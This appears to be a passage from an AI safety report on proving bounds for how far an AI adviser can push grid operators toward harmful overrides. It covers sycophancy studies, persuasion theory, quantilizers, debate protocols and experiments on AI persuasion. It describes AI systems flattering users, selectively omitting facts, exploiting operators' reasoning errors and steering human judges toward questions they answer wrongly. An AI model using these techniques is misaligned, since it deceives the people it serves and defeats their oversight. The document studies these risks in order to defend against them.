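Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a similar mistake over whole conversations. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states an opinion about a yes-or-no question. With probability π, the chatbot answers with whichever claim most supports that opinion, true or invented. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen true fact. The user starts undecided and updates by Bayes' rule, believing the chatbot is impartial. The simulation counts how often this user becomes 99% sure of the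 wrong answer.

If the user had known the chatbot's strategy, this could have happened in at most 1 of 99 conversations, because evidence that justifies 99% confidence in a belief must be 99 times as common when the belief is right as when it is wrong. The rate for a user who wrongly trusted the chatbot rose with π, reaching one half at π = 1. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that π is between 50% and 70% for a range of frontier models.

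They then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but a chatbot with a π of only 10% still misled significantly more users than an impartial one. Warning users worked better. A warned user initially considers every value of π equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the question together. When the chatbot could invent facts, the rate stayed above the impartial one for π between 10% and 50%, then declined once π reached 60%, because constant agreement makes the chatbot's bias easier to detect. A chatbot limited to true facts misled warned users more often than one that could also invent them, presumably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

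The bound limits how often a rational reader ends up convinced of a falsehood but doesn't rule it out, so some error among warned users is consistent with it. The reader also doesn't have to know whether any particular message is honest. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank publishes either its official report or a message chosen by a political leader, and a firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which it has read. The firm's beliefs still average back to its prior if it is right about how often the leader interferes and what the leader would write. Even the developers of an AI adviser with billions of trained parameters could hardly give operators an equivalent description of it.

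A reader can also be wrong about what causes what. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses a sender who wants to convince a receiver that two things do not affect each other, although they do. A sophisticated receiver cannot be convinced, but a naive one sometimes can, through what the paper calls "persuasion by nitpicking". The sender exposes a mistake elsewhere in the receiver's picture of causes and effects, then offers a replacement that fits the facts but also omits the true connection. For example, an adviser might correctly point out that an operator has misunderstood the cooling system, but leave out of the explanation that an override damages the line.

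### Readers who update wrongly

A developer could allow for imperfect reasoning by assuming that the operator's belief is never more than δ above what Bayes' rule gives. An operator whose belief reaches the threshold t then has evidence that would bring a Bayesian's belief to at least t − δ, so the bound becomes p/(t − δ). With t at one half and δ at 0.1, the bound is 1.25 in 10,000. The claim would pass if relays failed in only 1 of 25,000 shifts. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) also assumes a nearly Bayesian receiver, which in its setting with quadratic costs means that the receiver chooses almost the best action.

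Mild exaggeration can lead to a large δ, however. Take the odds of a fault, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no fault. Suppose a message that should multiply these odds by L multiplies them by Lᵝ instead, where β = 1 is correct updating. With faults in 1 of 20,000 shifts and a threshold of one half, the bounds are:

| β | Overrides per 10,000 shifts, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
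| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 14 |
| 2 | 71 |

At β = 1.2, the operator is ready to override when a Bayesian would put the probability of a fault at 16%, which corresponds to a δ of 0.34. The effect is so strong because the adviser has to move the operator from odds of about 1 in 20,000 to even odds, and the effect of an exponent grows with the size of that shift.

A proof gets no protection if people make a different error, treating related pieces of evidence as independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2018) shows that a sender can move such readers' average belief in any direction, so it no longer equals the prior. In the control room example, if one sensor looks suspicious and the adviser mentions it in three messages, an operator who counts these as three independent readings raises their belief from 1 in 20,000 to 98%.

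In a later version, Levy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states and a sender who wants the reader to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one. With a single signal, the sender succeeds a third of the time. With ten signals, each correct 60% of the time, the sender succeeds two thirds of the time. When the truth is "yes", the sender makes all ten signals "yes" with probability one third, and exactly four "yes" and six "no" with probability two thirds. Each signal taken alone is still right 60% of the time, as the reader expects, but seeing six "no" signals and four "yes" signals makes the reader believe "no". As the number of signals grows, the success rate approaches 100%. Levy and colleagues contrast this with an example from Alonso and Câmara, in which a wrong prior does not allow such complete manipulation.

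How a sender divides its evidence may also matter. Sending information in several steps never helps the sender when the receiver is Bayesian, but *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) proves that it does help in several standard settings when the receiver systematically distorts the Bayesian answer. An experiment with single messages would miss this gain, so developers would have to test whole conversations.

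Economists have mostly studied these distortions from the sender's side. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for instance, looks for investigations that serve an inexperienced prosecutor well even though the judge knows the prior and the prosecutor doesn't. A safety proof can't rely on the sender being ignorant. It should assume that the sender knows exactly how the receiver updates, as *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) does, following earlier work by De Clippel and Zhang. An adviser that reads operators' replies every night could learn a good deal about how they update.

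### Staying close to what people would write

A quantilizer limits the AI's messages and needs no theory of how people reason. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI had announced in *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a reference distribution, such as the messages that experienced colleagues send to operators, and a score, such as how well a message explains the plan. The quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring messages that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution, then draws one at random in proportion to its original probability. Lowering q from 1 towards zero moves the quantilizer from imitating the colleagues to picking the highest-scoring message they could conceivably send.

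Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property on which the guarantee rests. Let D(m) be the probability of message m in the reference distribution and Q(m) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the other messages multiplies the probability of those that remain by at most 1/q, so Q(m) ≤ D(m)/q. If h(m) is the probability of an override after message m, the reference messages lead to overrides at the rate c = Σ D(m) · h(m), and the quantilizer's at the rate

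Σ Q(m) · h(m) ≤ Σ D(m) · h(m)/q = c/q.

With c at 1 in 100,000 and q at 0.1, this gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, and the claim just passes. At q = 0.01 the bound is 1 in 1,000 and the claim fails. At q = 0.1, the bound is reached only if all the harm comes from messages in the best-scoring tenth, so it holds even if the score rewards overrides without anyone knowing. Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guaranteed result for the same limit on harm.

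An author replying to readers of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A developer can avoid training one by drawing ten messages from the reference distribution and sending the one with the highest score. A harmful message can be sent only if it is among the ten, so the rate of overrides is at most 10c, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

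The rate c must count the harm that messages cause without subtracting the harm they prevent. Suppose that in 100,000 shifts, colleagues' messages cause five overrides and prevent five others. The net effect is zero, but the best-scoring tenth may include every message that causes an override and none that prevents one. The quantilizer could then add 50 overrides per 100,000 shifts, five times the limit. Carey proves more generally that quantilization loses its guarantee if the part of the outcome that the score leaves out can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

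The factor applies to each selection, so it multiplies when the adviser selects more than once. If the adviser sends two messages in a shift and draws each from the best tenth, a particular pair can be 100 times as likely as it would be from colleagues. The bound then rises to 1 in 1,000, and the claim fails. To stay within a factor of 10, the adviser would have to draw each of two messages from the best 32%, or each of ten from the best 79%, which is very little selection. The adviser could instead write one long briefing per shift and select only once, but then it couldn't answer questions.

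Operators' memories cause the same problem over longer periods. Suppose colleagues complain about the relay in 5% of shifts, and the score favours such complaints. The quantilizer may then complain in half of all shifts, or about 15 times in a month of 30 shifts. If colleagues complained independently in 5% of shifts, they would complain 15 or more times in only about 2 of every trillion months. No records could show how operators behave after such a month, and c describes operators who have never had one. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

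### Is human writing a safe reference?

People threaten, flatter and deceive each other in writing, so a distribution of human messages includes some manipulation. The bound still holds, because c already includes the overrides these messages cause. But their presence limits how strongly a developer can select for high scores. If 1 in 1,000 reference messages is manipulative and the score favours manipulation, the adviser may manipulate in 1 of 100 messages at q = 0.1 and in every message at q = 0.001.

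The choice of reference therefore matters. Messages from a control room's own staff have a measurable and probably low c, but they cover only what staff write about. Text from the internet covers nearly everything, including fraud, but nobody has measured how grid operators respond to it. A proof that applied the staff's c to messages from the internet would be invalid, because that value may not hold for them.

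In practice, a developer would train a language model to imitate the staff, and it would do so imperfectly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines systems that must stay close to such a model. A Bayesian imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the trusted people would do, but because it is uncertain about them, it also gives some probability to things they would never do. A system can do those things and still stay close to the imitator. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the model's messages is a strange order that no colleague would write and every operator obeys. Then c for the model is 2 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and the claim fails at q = 0.1.

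The developer should therefore measure c with the model's own unselected messages. This takes about 300,000 shifts without an override, the same number as for a single message on a fixed list. But it also covers free text, because the quantilizer requires only the average rate over the whole distribution.

Closeness also has to mean closeness for every message. When developers train language models on human ratings, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the measure they use, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

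KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the new distribution and Q the original. The paper shows that this penalty does not solve the problem of errors in the reward when those errors are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme ones are not rare enough.

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare event becomes much more likely, as with entropy. A divergence of one bit allows the rate of overrides to rise from 1 in 100,000 to 8.6%. To guarantee a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.0002 bits. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 can have a divergence of 3.3 bits and still meet that guarantee, because it makes no message more than ten times as likely.

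### The price of a better adviser

A smaller q gives better messages and a weaker bound. If the scores of colleagues' messages follow a bell curve, the trade looks like this:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above colleagues | Overrides per 10,000 shifts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 100 |

Moving from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by ten, and so does moving from 0.1 to 0.01, but the second step improves the score by only half as much. The control room can tolerate only the first tenfold increase.

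A message with a higher score may also not be a better message. Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately misleading scores. In pinball, for example, a program could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers did better in all three games than programs that simply maximised the score. The results were weaker against plain imitation of human players. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in pinball and a driving game. Pinball was the only one of the three games where the theory provided a guarantee, and that guarantee protects against disaster but does not ensure an improvement.

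For an advanced system, the more serious restriction is on new ideas. Suppose colleagues would write a certain kind of explanation once in a million messages. The adviser can send such explanations reliably only if q is at most one in a million, but c/q is then at least 10, which gives no bound. At q = 0.1, it can send them in at most 1 of 100,000 shifts, even if one of them is right for tonight's fault. The adviser can be as good as its human colleagues on a good day, at any hour without getting tired, but it cannot be much more original than they are.

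### Relying on either assumption

Assuming that operators update rationally places far fewer limits on the adviser, which may write anything, including lies, and may be more capable than any human. The proof then requires operators to know how often relays fail, keep the same threshold, recognise repeated evidence and understand how the adviser selects what to tell them. A developer can train operators in the first three but not the fourth, because nobody knows the adviser's selection rule.

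If the adviser's messages are close to human messages, the proof can assume less about people. Operators may be gullible or bad at probability, provided they respond to the adviser as they responded to the reference messages when the developer measured c. That could fail if they trust a machine more than a colleague, so they should believe during the measurement that the messages come from the adviser. The developer can enforce closeness in software by counting how many messages the system draws before it sends one. Closeness is therefore the more defensible of the two assumptions, but an adviser that satisfies it seldom contributes anything new.

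If the adviser is a quantilizer and at least one of the two assumptions about operators is true, overrides occur at no more than the larger of p/t and c/q. Both are 1 in 10,000 in the control room, so the claim passes even if the author can't tell which assumption is true. It fails if both are false, and a single change in the operators could make both false. After a year of good advice, operators may stop weighing the adviser's reports and simply act on them. They would then neither update on evidence nor resemble the people on whom the developer measured c.

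## Bounding the errors of a human judge when the system picks the questions

So far, the people in the proof have been readers who may do something harmful after a message. In some proposals, people also judge whether the system's output is correct, because no software can. In the control room, an engineer might review the adviser's explanation of an unfamiliar fault before the operator sees it. If the engineer approves a false explanation, the safety argument can fail even if the operator behaves as assumed. The proof therefore needs a bound on the engineer's mistakes. The adviser can influence those mistakes too, because its output determines what the engineer has to judge.

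### The judge in an AI debate

In AI debate, a well-developed proposal of this kind, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about whether an answer is correct. Alice defends the answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and Bob picks one that he disputes. Alice then splits that claim, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a human judge to settle directly. Training rewards the winner. If Alice splits every claim into ten parts and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million final claims, but the judge settles only one. The hope is that a false answer always depends on some false final claim, and that Bob can lead the judge to it.

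Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on this method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
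- An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

They do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

The second claim depends on people. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with M, a hypothetical procedure that examines every claim in the tree and puts all the final ones to the judge. M would take far too many resources to run, and the debate is meant to give nearly the same result with far fewer. Matching M is useful only if M's result is true, which requires a competent judge. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. A developer could test judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere, and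 they may have biases that nobody has thought to look for.

The judge in their design is also a model that imitates people, so the developer has to bound the imitation's errors as well, including deliberate ones. Even a judge who never errs might not be enough. If Alice uses a term in one sense in one branch and another sense elsewhere, every final claim can be true while the conclusion is false.

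The fourth claim restricts where debate can be used. If the agent takes n actions between checks, a fraction ε of them are bad, and an unacceptable outcome takes Z bad actions, then ε · n has to stay well below Z. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging research would take many bad actions, but in the control room one approved message may be enough. If the engineer approves a false explanation in 1% of shifts and each such approval could lead to an override, the worst case is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

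### Noise and systematic error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, stated the assumption about the judge formally for the UK AI Security Institute. He models the human as a function

H : X → ΔY,

which takes a question from X and returns a probability distribution over the answers in Y. It returns a distribution because people do not always give the same answer to the same question. Complexity theorists call such a black box an oracle, so here the oracle is the person and not the AI. H is a response function like the operator's, with questions in place of messages. The assumption is then "M(H) is safe", which means that the full procedure M would give a safe result if H answered all its questions.

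For this to be true, M has to handle two kinds of error. One is random noise. If each engineer independently has a 90% chance of getting a question right, the majority of eleven engineers is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The other is systematic error. If all the engineers learned from the same faulty manual that a certain pattern of readings is harmless, they will give the same wrong answer however many of them M asks. M can then avoid the error only by asking a different question, such as what physical process produces those readings.

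Many methods in this field reduce noise but not systematic error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses repeated, independent queries to a random oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Buhl and colleagues would accept a research paper only if it passed several separate debates. None of these would reliably correct the faulty manual. Irving later gave an example of systematic error from his own field: many organisations plan to have AI systems do safety research under human oversight, and people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

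Since M(H) is unlikely to be safe if people make many systematic errors, Irving proposed a weaker assumption, claim G, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which questions H gets wrong.

On its own, claim G offers little protection against a system that chooses the questions. Suppose the engineer may have to answer any of 1,000 equally common questions and gets 10 of them wrong, which is an error rate of 1% on questions drawn at random. A system that knows those 10 questions and can steer every debate to one of them gets an error every time, even though the rate for random questions is still 1%.

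Between these extremes, suppose the system can make no question more than κ times as likely as it is under μ. The error rate is then at most κ · ε, for the same reason that a quantilizer's override rate is at most c/q. With ε at 1%, a κ of 10 allows errors in 10% of debates, and a κ of 100 allows errors in all of them. Even if the system is not malicious, training pushes Alice towards arguments that end on questions where the judge wrongly sides with her, because she wins those debates.

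The problem also arises outside debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who checks a single system's claims by asking follow-up questions. Because the system's answers can steer which questions come next, the limit on how often a false claim passes has to hold after every possible dialogue. An output-dependent envelope must also hold after every possible dialogue.

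### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's protocol protects against errors in unknown places by letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers. Bob may overrule them for any reason, but only on a fraction ε of the questions, measured under μ.

Suppose Alice claims that a relay is sound, and the agreed rule is that it is sound if at least 50 of its last 99 test records show normal operation. The engineer judges each record. These 99 questions are among the 1,000 equally common ones, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 10 of the 1,000 answers.

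If the relay is not sound, at most 49 records are really normal. The engineer's ten errors could raise the count to 59, but Bob can bring it back down to 49, so Alice loses. If 66 records are normal and the engineer judges them all correctly, Bob can lower the count only to 56, so Alice wins. If 52 are normal, Bob needs to overrule only three correct answers to defeat a true claim. In the worst case, where the engineer's ten errors also count against Alice, she needs 70 normal records to be sure of winning. The protocol rejects false claims, but it also rejects true ones with small margins.

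In general, if Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to a fraction ε of errors. Irving is less sure what can be proved for real systems. Bob must also be able to find the weak points in Alice's argument. Irving later said that Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if they are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or context, but that this fails if she is a much stronger model.

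With 1,000 questions, Bob could simply write down the ten he wants to overrule. With free text there are far too many possible questions for a list, so Irving proposed using a frozen copy of Bob instead:

1. Someone poses the main question.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. For any smaller question, they can ask Cliff whether Bob will overrule the judge. They reset Cliff to the saved state each time, which keeps his answers consistent.
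3. They draw random questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Bob sets the answer to every question that Cliff rejects, and the person answers the rest.

The third step takes little work because it needs only Cliff's answers, not the correct ones. But Cliff must work out in advance which questions will matter anywhere in the debate. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but he did not know how, because different branches can lead to the same question.

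The protocol still needs claim G, and therefore a choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions engineers normally face, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. The induced distribution is easy to observe by running debates, but records of engineers' ordinary work do not show how often they are wrong on such questions, and further training can change which questions come up. The natural distribution is closer to the available evidence, but strange questions are so rare in it that Bob can overrule the judge on all of them and use almost none of his allowance.

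### Which arguments survive a few wrong answers?

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online discussions of AI safety, showed how much harm this could do in a comment on Irving's post. He replaced the human with an oracle that always answers correctly whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Suppose the debate is about one program, and Alice cannot prove the answer herself. Bob can overrule every oracle answer that bears on that program, because those answers make up a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice then loses even though the oracle is never wrong. In the control room, if only eight of the 1,000 questions bear on tonight's fault, Bob can overrule the answers to all eight, since he is allowed ten, and so block any explanation of the fault.

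Dai asked what kinds of questions have arguments that survive such errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer with a protocol in which Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose again that a claim is true if at least 50 of 99 smaller claims are true. If the main claim is false but Alice says that 66 of the smaller claims are true, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie by picking one at random. If she says that exactly 50 are true, a single false one overturns her conclusion, so Bob's chance may be only 1 in 50.

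Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debate continues in the same way for d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false final claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, the debate has to be repeated on the order of 64 times in the first case and 125,000 times in the second. The full tree has about 970,000 final claims.

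They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate did. Further progress would require assumptions about how a person's answers to different questions are related. Their guarantee holds for each question, whereas the debate protocol it improves on had a guarantee only on average. But the guarantee assumes that the judge answers correctly about the final claim, so a systematic error there would still decide the debate.

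Chen and colleagues use a similar condition to do without Bob. A verifier can check a single system's work with few human judgements if changing a small fraction of the answers would not change the result. This condition concerns the answers used in one computation. An engineer who is wrong on 1% of all questions may be wrong on most of those used in tonight's computation, so claim G does not ensure that the condition holds.

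There is little evidence on whether realistic tasks are robust enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports tests on 50 images selected so that the computations would be robust. The experimenters also picked at random which parts of each image to put to the judge, whereas in a debate an opponent would choose them. These tests show that the method can run, but not how often a real argument would meet the robustness condition.

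### Setting the error rate

Dai also asked how anyone could find the right value of ε. Experiments can measure an error rate only on questions with known answers, and people would use debate mainly on questions without them. Even with known answers, an engineer would have to judge about 300 questions without error before we could conclude with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1%.

Irving replied that where more effort produces more accurate answers, a developer can compare ordinary judges with a team of experts who have more time. This requires knowing μ, which he admitted is hard. The comparison also misses any error that the experts share, such as one from the faulty manual.

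Irving's other suggestion was to set ε as high as the task allows. The developer raises Bob's allowance until the debates stop making progress on the task, then lowers it a little. Irving called this option not amazing but probably necessary for many safety parameters. It gives the most protection possible while keeping the system useful, but it provides no evidence about how often people err. If the largest workable allowance is 1% and engineers are wrong on 3% of questions, the guarantee is vacuous.

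Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation can also push their errors in a predictable direction. An author could treat the judge's condition as part of the question, so that "Is this reading normal?" asked at four in the morning counts as a different question from the same words asked at noon. The developer would then have to measure errors at both times.

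### Questions far from familiar ground

In a separate exchange, Dai argued that people's judgement may fail on the unfamiliar questions that advanced AI will raise. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those people usually get right. Dai said he was concerned that if the most important questions are all of this kind, such a protocol would be safe but could not compete with less cautious systems.

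Irving also suggested replacing some human judgements with formal specifications, which people could check on familiar cases first. Dai doubted that this would work for philosophical questions, because philosophy is slow and several formal theories that once looked good turned out to have flaws. He also thought that people accept wrong philosophical arguments easily and are hard to talk out of them, so their slow process of making progress might not withstand an AI system trying to persuade them.

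Irving answered with an analogy to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but still works in a wide range of cases. Dai objected that nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories hold, and that a debate judged by Newtonian physics instead of people could end in disaster, especially if adversaries were involved. Irving replied that physicists know the energies and length scales at which they have tested the theory. A debate could therefore establish that an old theory does not settle a question, even if no human knows the theory that does. The AI systems would then know more than people could safely use. He thought this might be acceptable unless success depended on having the better theory, for example in a contest between AI systems. Dai still considered decision theory, the study of rational choice, far more confusing than this analogy suggests.

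Irving's analogy suits the control room, since engineers know the voltages and temperatures at which they have tested a relay, and a debate about a reading outside that range can end with "unknown". It is less convincing for moral questions. Another participant pointed out that some of them may have no true answer and instead require us to decide what we want. In that case, claim G has no clear meaning, because the judge has nothing to be wrong about.

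### How people judge answers from AI

Claim G treats the judge's errors as fixed before the debate begins. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, provide evidence that seeing a system's answer changes which errors the judge makes. They first re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and defers to a model that is right 75% of the time would score about 80%, but would catch none of the model's errors on the other questions. This advantage over the model alone disappears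 once the model can answer every question the person can.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller task, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They talked to a model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Its initial answer was right for exactly three of the four questions. Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

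In the longer task, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list was right on 73% of questions and the group without it on 74%, which was not a significant difference. Ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

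After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later wave that paid a $15 bonus for correct answers. This weakens Irving's suggestion that more time and effort can reveal a judge's errors, at least for judges who have already seen the system's answer. A judge who accepts that answer is wrong wherever the system is wrong, so the system determines where the errors in H are.

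These participants were not experts, the GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and neither experiment tested a full debate. Recchia and colleagues caution that the lack of benefit from these simple methods is weak evidence about human oversight of AI in general.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar effect with newer models and a larger set of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Three people judged each item, and they used the most common answer. In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

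| Assistance | Accuracy on all items, without and with help | Accuracy on items the model got wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% and 61.7% | 36.7% and 20.6% |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5% and 64.5% | 36.2% and 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people judged slightly more accurately overall but much less accurately on the items where the model was wrong, which are the ones a judge is there to catch. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop. Shi and colleagues note that their comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change. They also selected tasks that both people and models find hard, so these error rates do not indicate the value of ε on ordinary questions.

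On 12.7% of all items, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong. Always choosing the correct source would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78%. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, and the best selection rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. Human judges therefore have knowledge that the models lack, but no one has found a reliable way to tell when to trust the human judgment.

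Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them the model's, or giving them evidence without the model's conclusion. In the control room, the engineer could record what they think the relay readings show before opening the adviser's explanation. The wording of the explanation could not then affect that first judgement. If a fixed form showed every reading, the adviser also could not influence the judgement by leaving some readings out.

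## Measuring how far people can be moved

An envelope for the control room contains numbers, such as the highest rate at which operators override the relay after any message the adviser may send. The proof assumes these numbers, so someone has to measure them. Researchers have measured how far AI systems can change what people think and do, in some cases with tens of thousands of participants. Nearly all of these experiments report an average effect, but a proof needs an upper limit that holds for the most susceptible people and the most effective messages.

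### The same average can hide very different risks

Let hᵢ(m) be the probability that operator i overrides the relay after message m. A simple experiment picks operators and messages at random and estimates the average of hᵢ(m) over both. The number a proof needs is usually larger, and depends on what the adviser knows and what the claim covers:

| Situation | Number the proof needs |
|---|---|
| The adviser cannot tell operators apart | The average over operators for the worst message |
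| The adviser knows who is on duty, and the claim covers all shifts together | The average over operators when each gets the message that is worst for them |
| The claim must hold for every single operator | The worst operator with the worst message |

In symbols,

max over m of mean over i of hᵢ(m) ≤ mean over i of max over m of hᵢ(m) ≤ max over i and m of hᵢ(m).

The gap between an average and these numbers can be very large. Suppose an operator's inclination to override follows a bell curve across shifts, and the operator overrides when it passes a threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, which happens in 1 in 100,000 shifts. If the adviser raises every operator's inclination by 0.1 standard deviations, the rate rises to 1.6 in 100,000. If it instead raises the inclination of 2% of operators by 5 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rise is still 0.1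 standard deviations, but the rate is about 1,540 in 100,000, or 154 times the limit.

Small shifts matter even when everyone responds alike, because the override is so rare. A rise of 0.55 standard deviations for all operators multiplies the rate by ten, which brings it to the limit, and a rise of one standard deviation multiplies it by 55.

### Contests between AI systems and human persuaders

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The model was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The effect is the difference in final agreement between participants who talked to these models and a control group that had no persuasive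 conversation.

The conditions moved people by 9.4 points on average. A conversation had a 41% to 52% larger effect than a 200-word message by the same model. The effect was 10.6 points when the model was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when it was instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Personal information about the participant added 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI system built for maximum persuasion would be, using the best combination of model, instructions, training and personal data. The best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky, so they used cross-fitting, which picks the combination with one part of the data and measures its effect with another. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points overall, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The overall estimate is about 1.7 times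 the average and is the closest these experiments come to measuring the most effective outputs. But it is still an average over people, and a combination they didn't try could be more persuasive.

Unlike the previous study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policies in writing for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

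| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average shift, in points | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected people | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best-performing persuaders could win £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in these first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average of 13.9 points.

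The most useful result for a designer came when the experimenters slowed the AI down. It had been writing 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. A limit on length and speed therefore reduces influence, by about 4 points in this experiment. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so the limit does not justify using an envelope measured with average colleagues.

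A ban on false statements would probably do less to limit persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In the 2025 experiments, a model instructed to make up information made more false claims than the same model with the ordinary instructions to use facts, but was not significantly more persuasive.

### How the average varies between people

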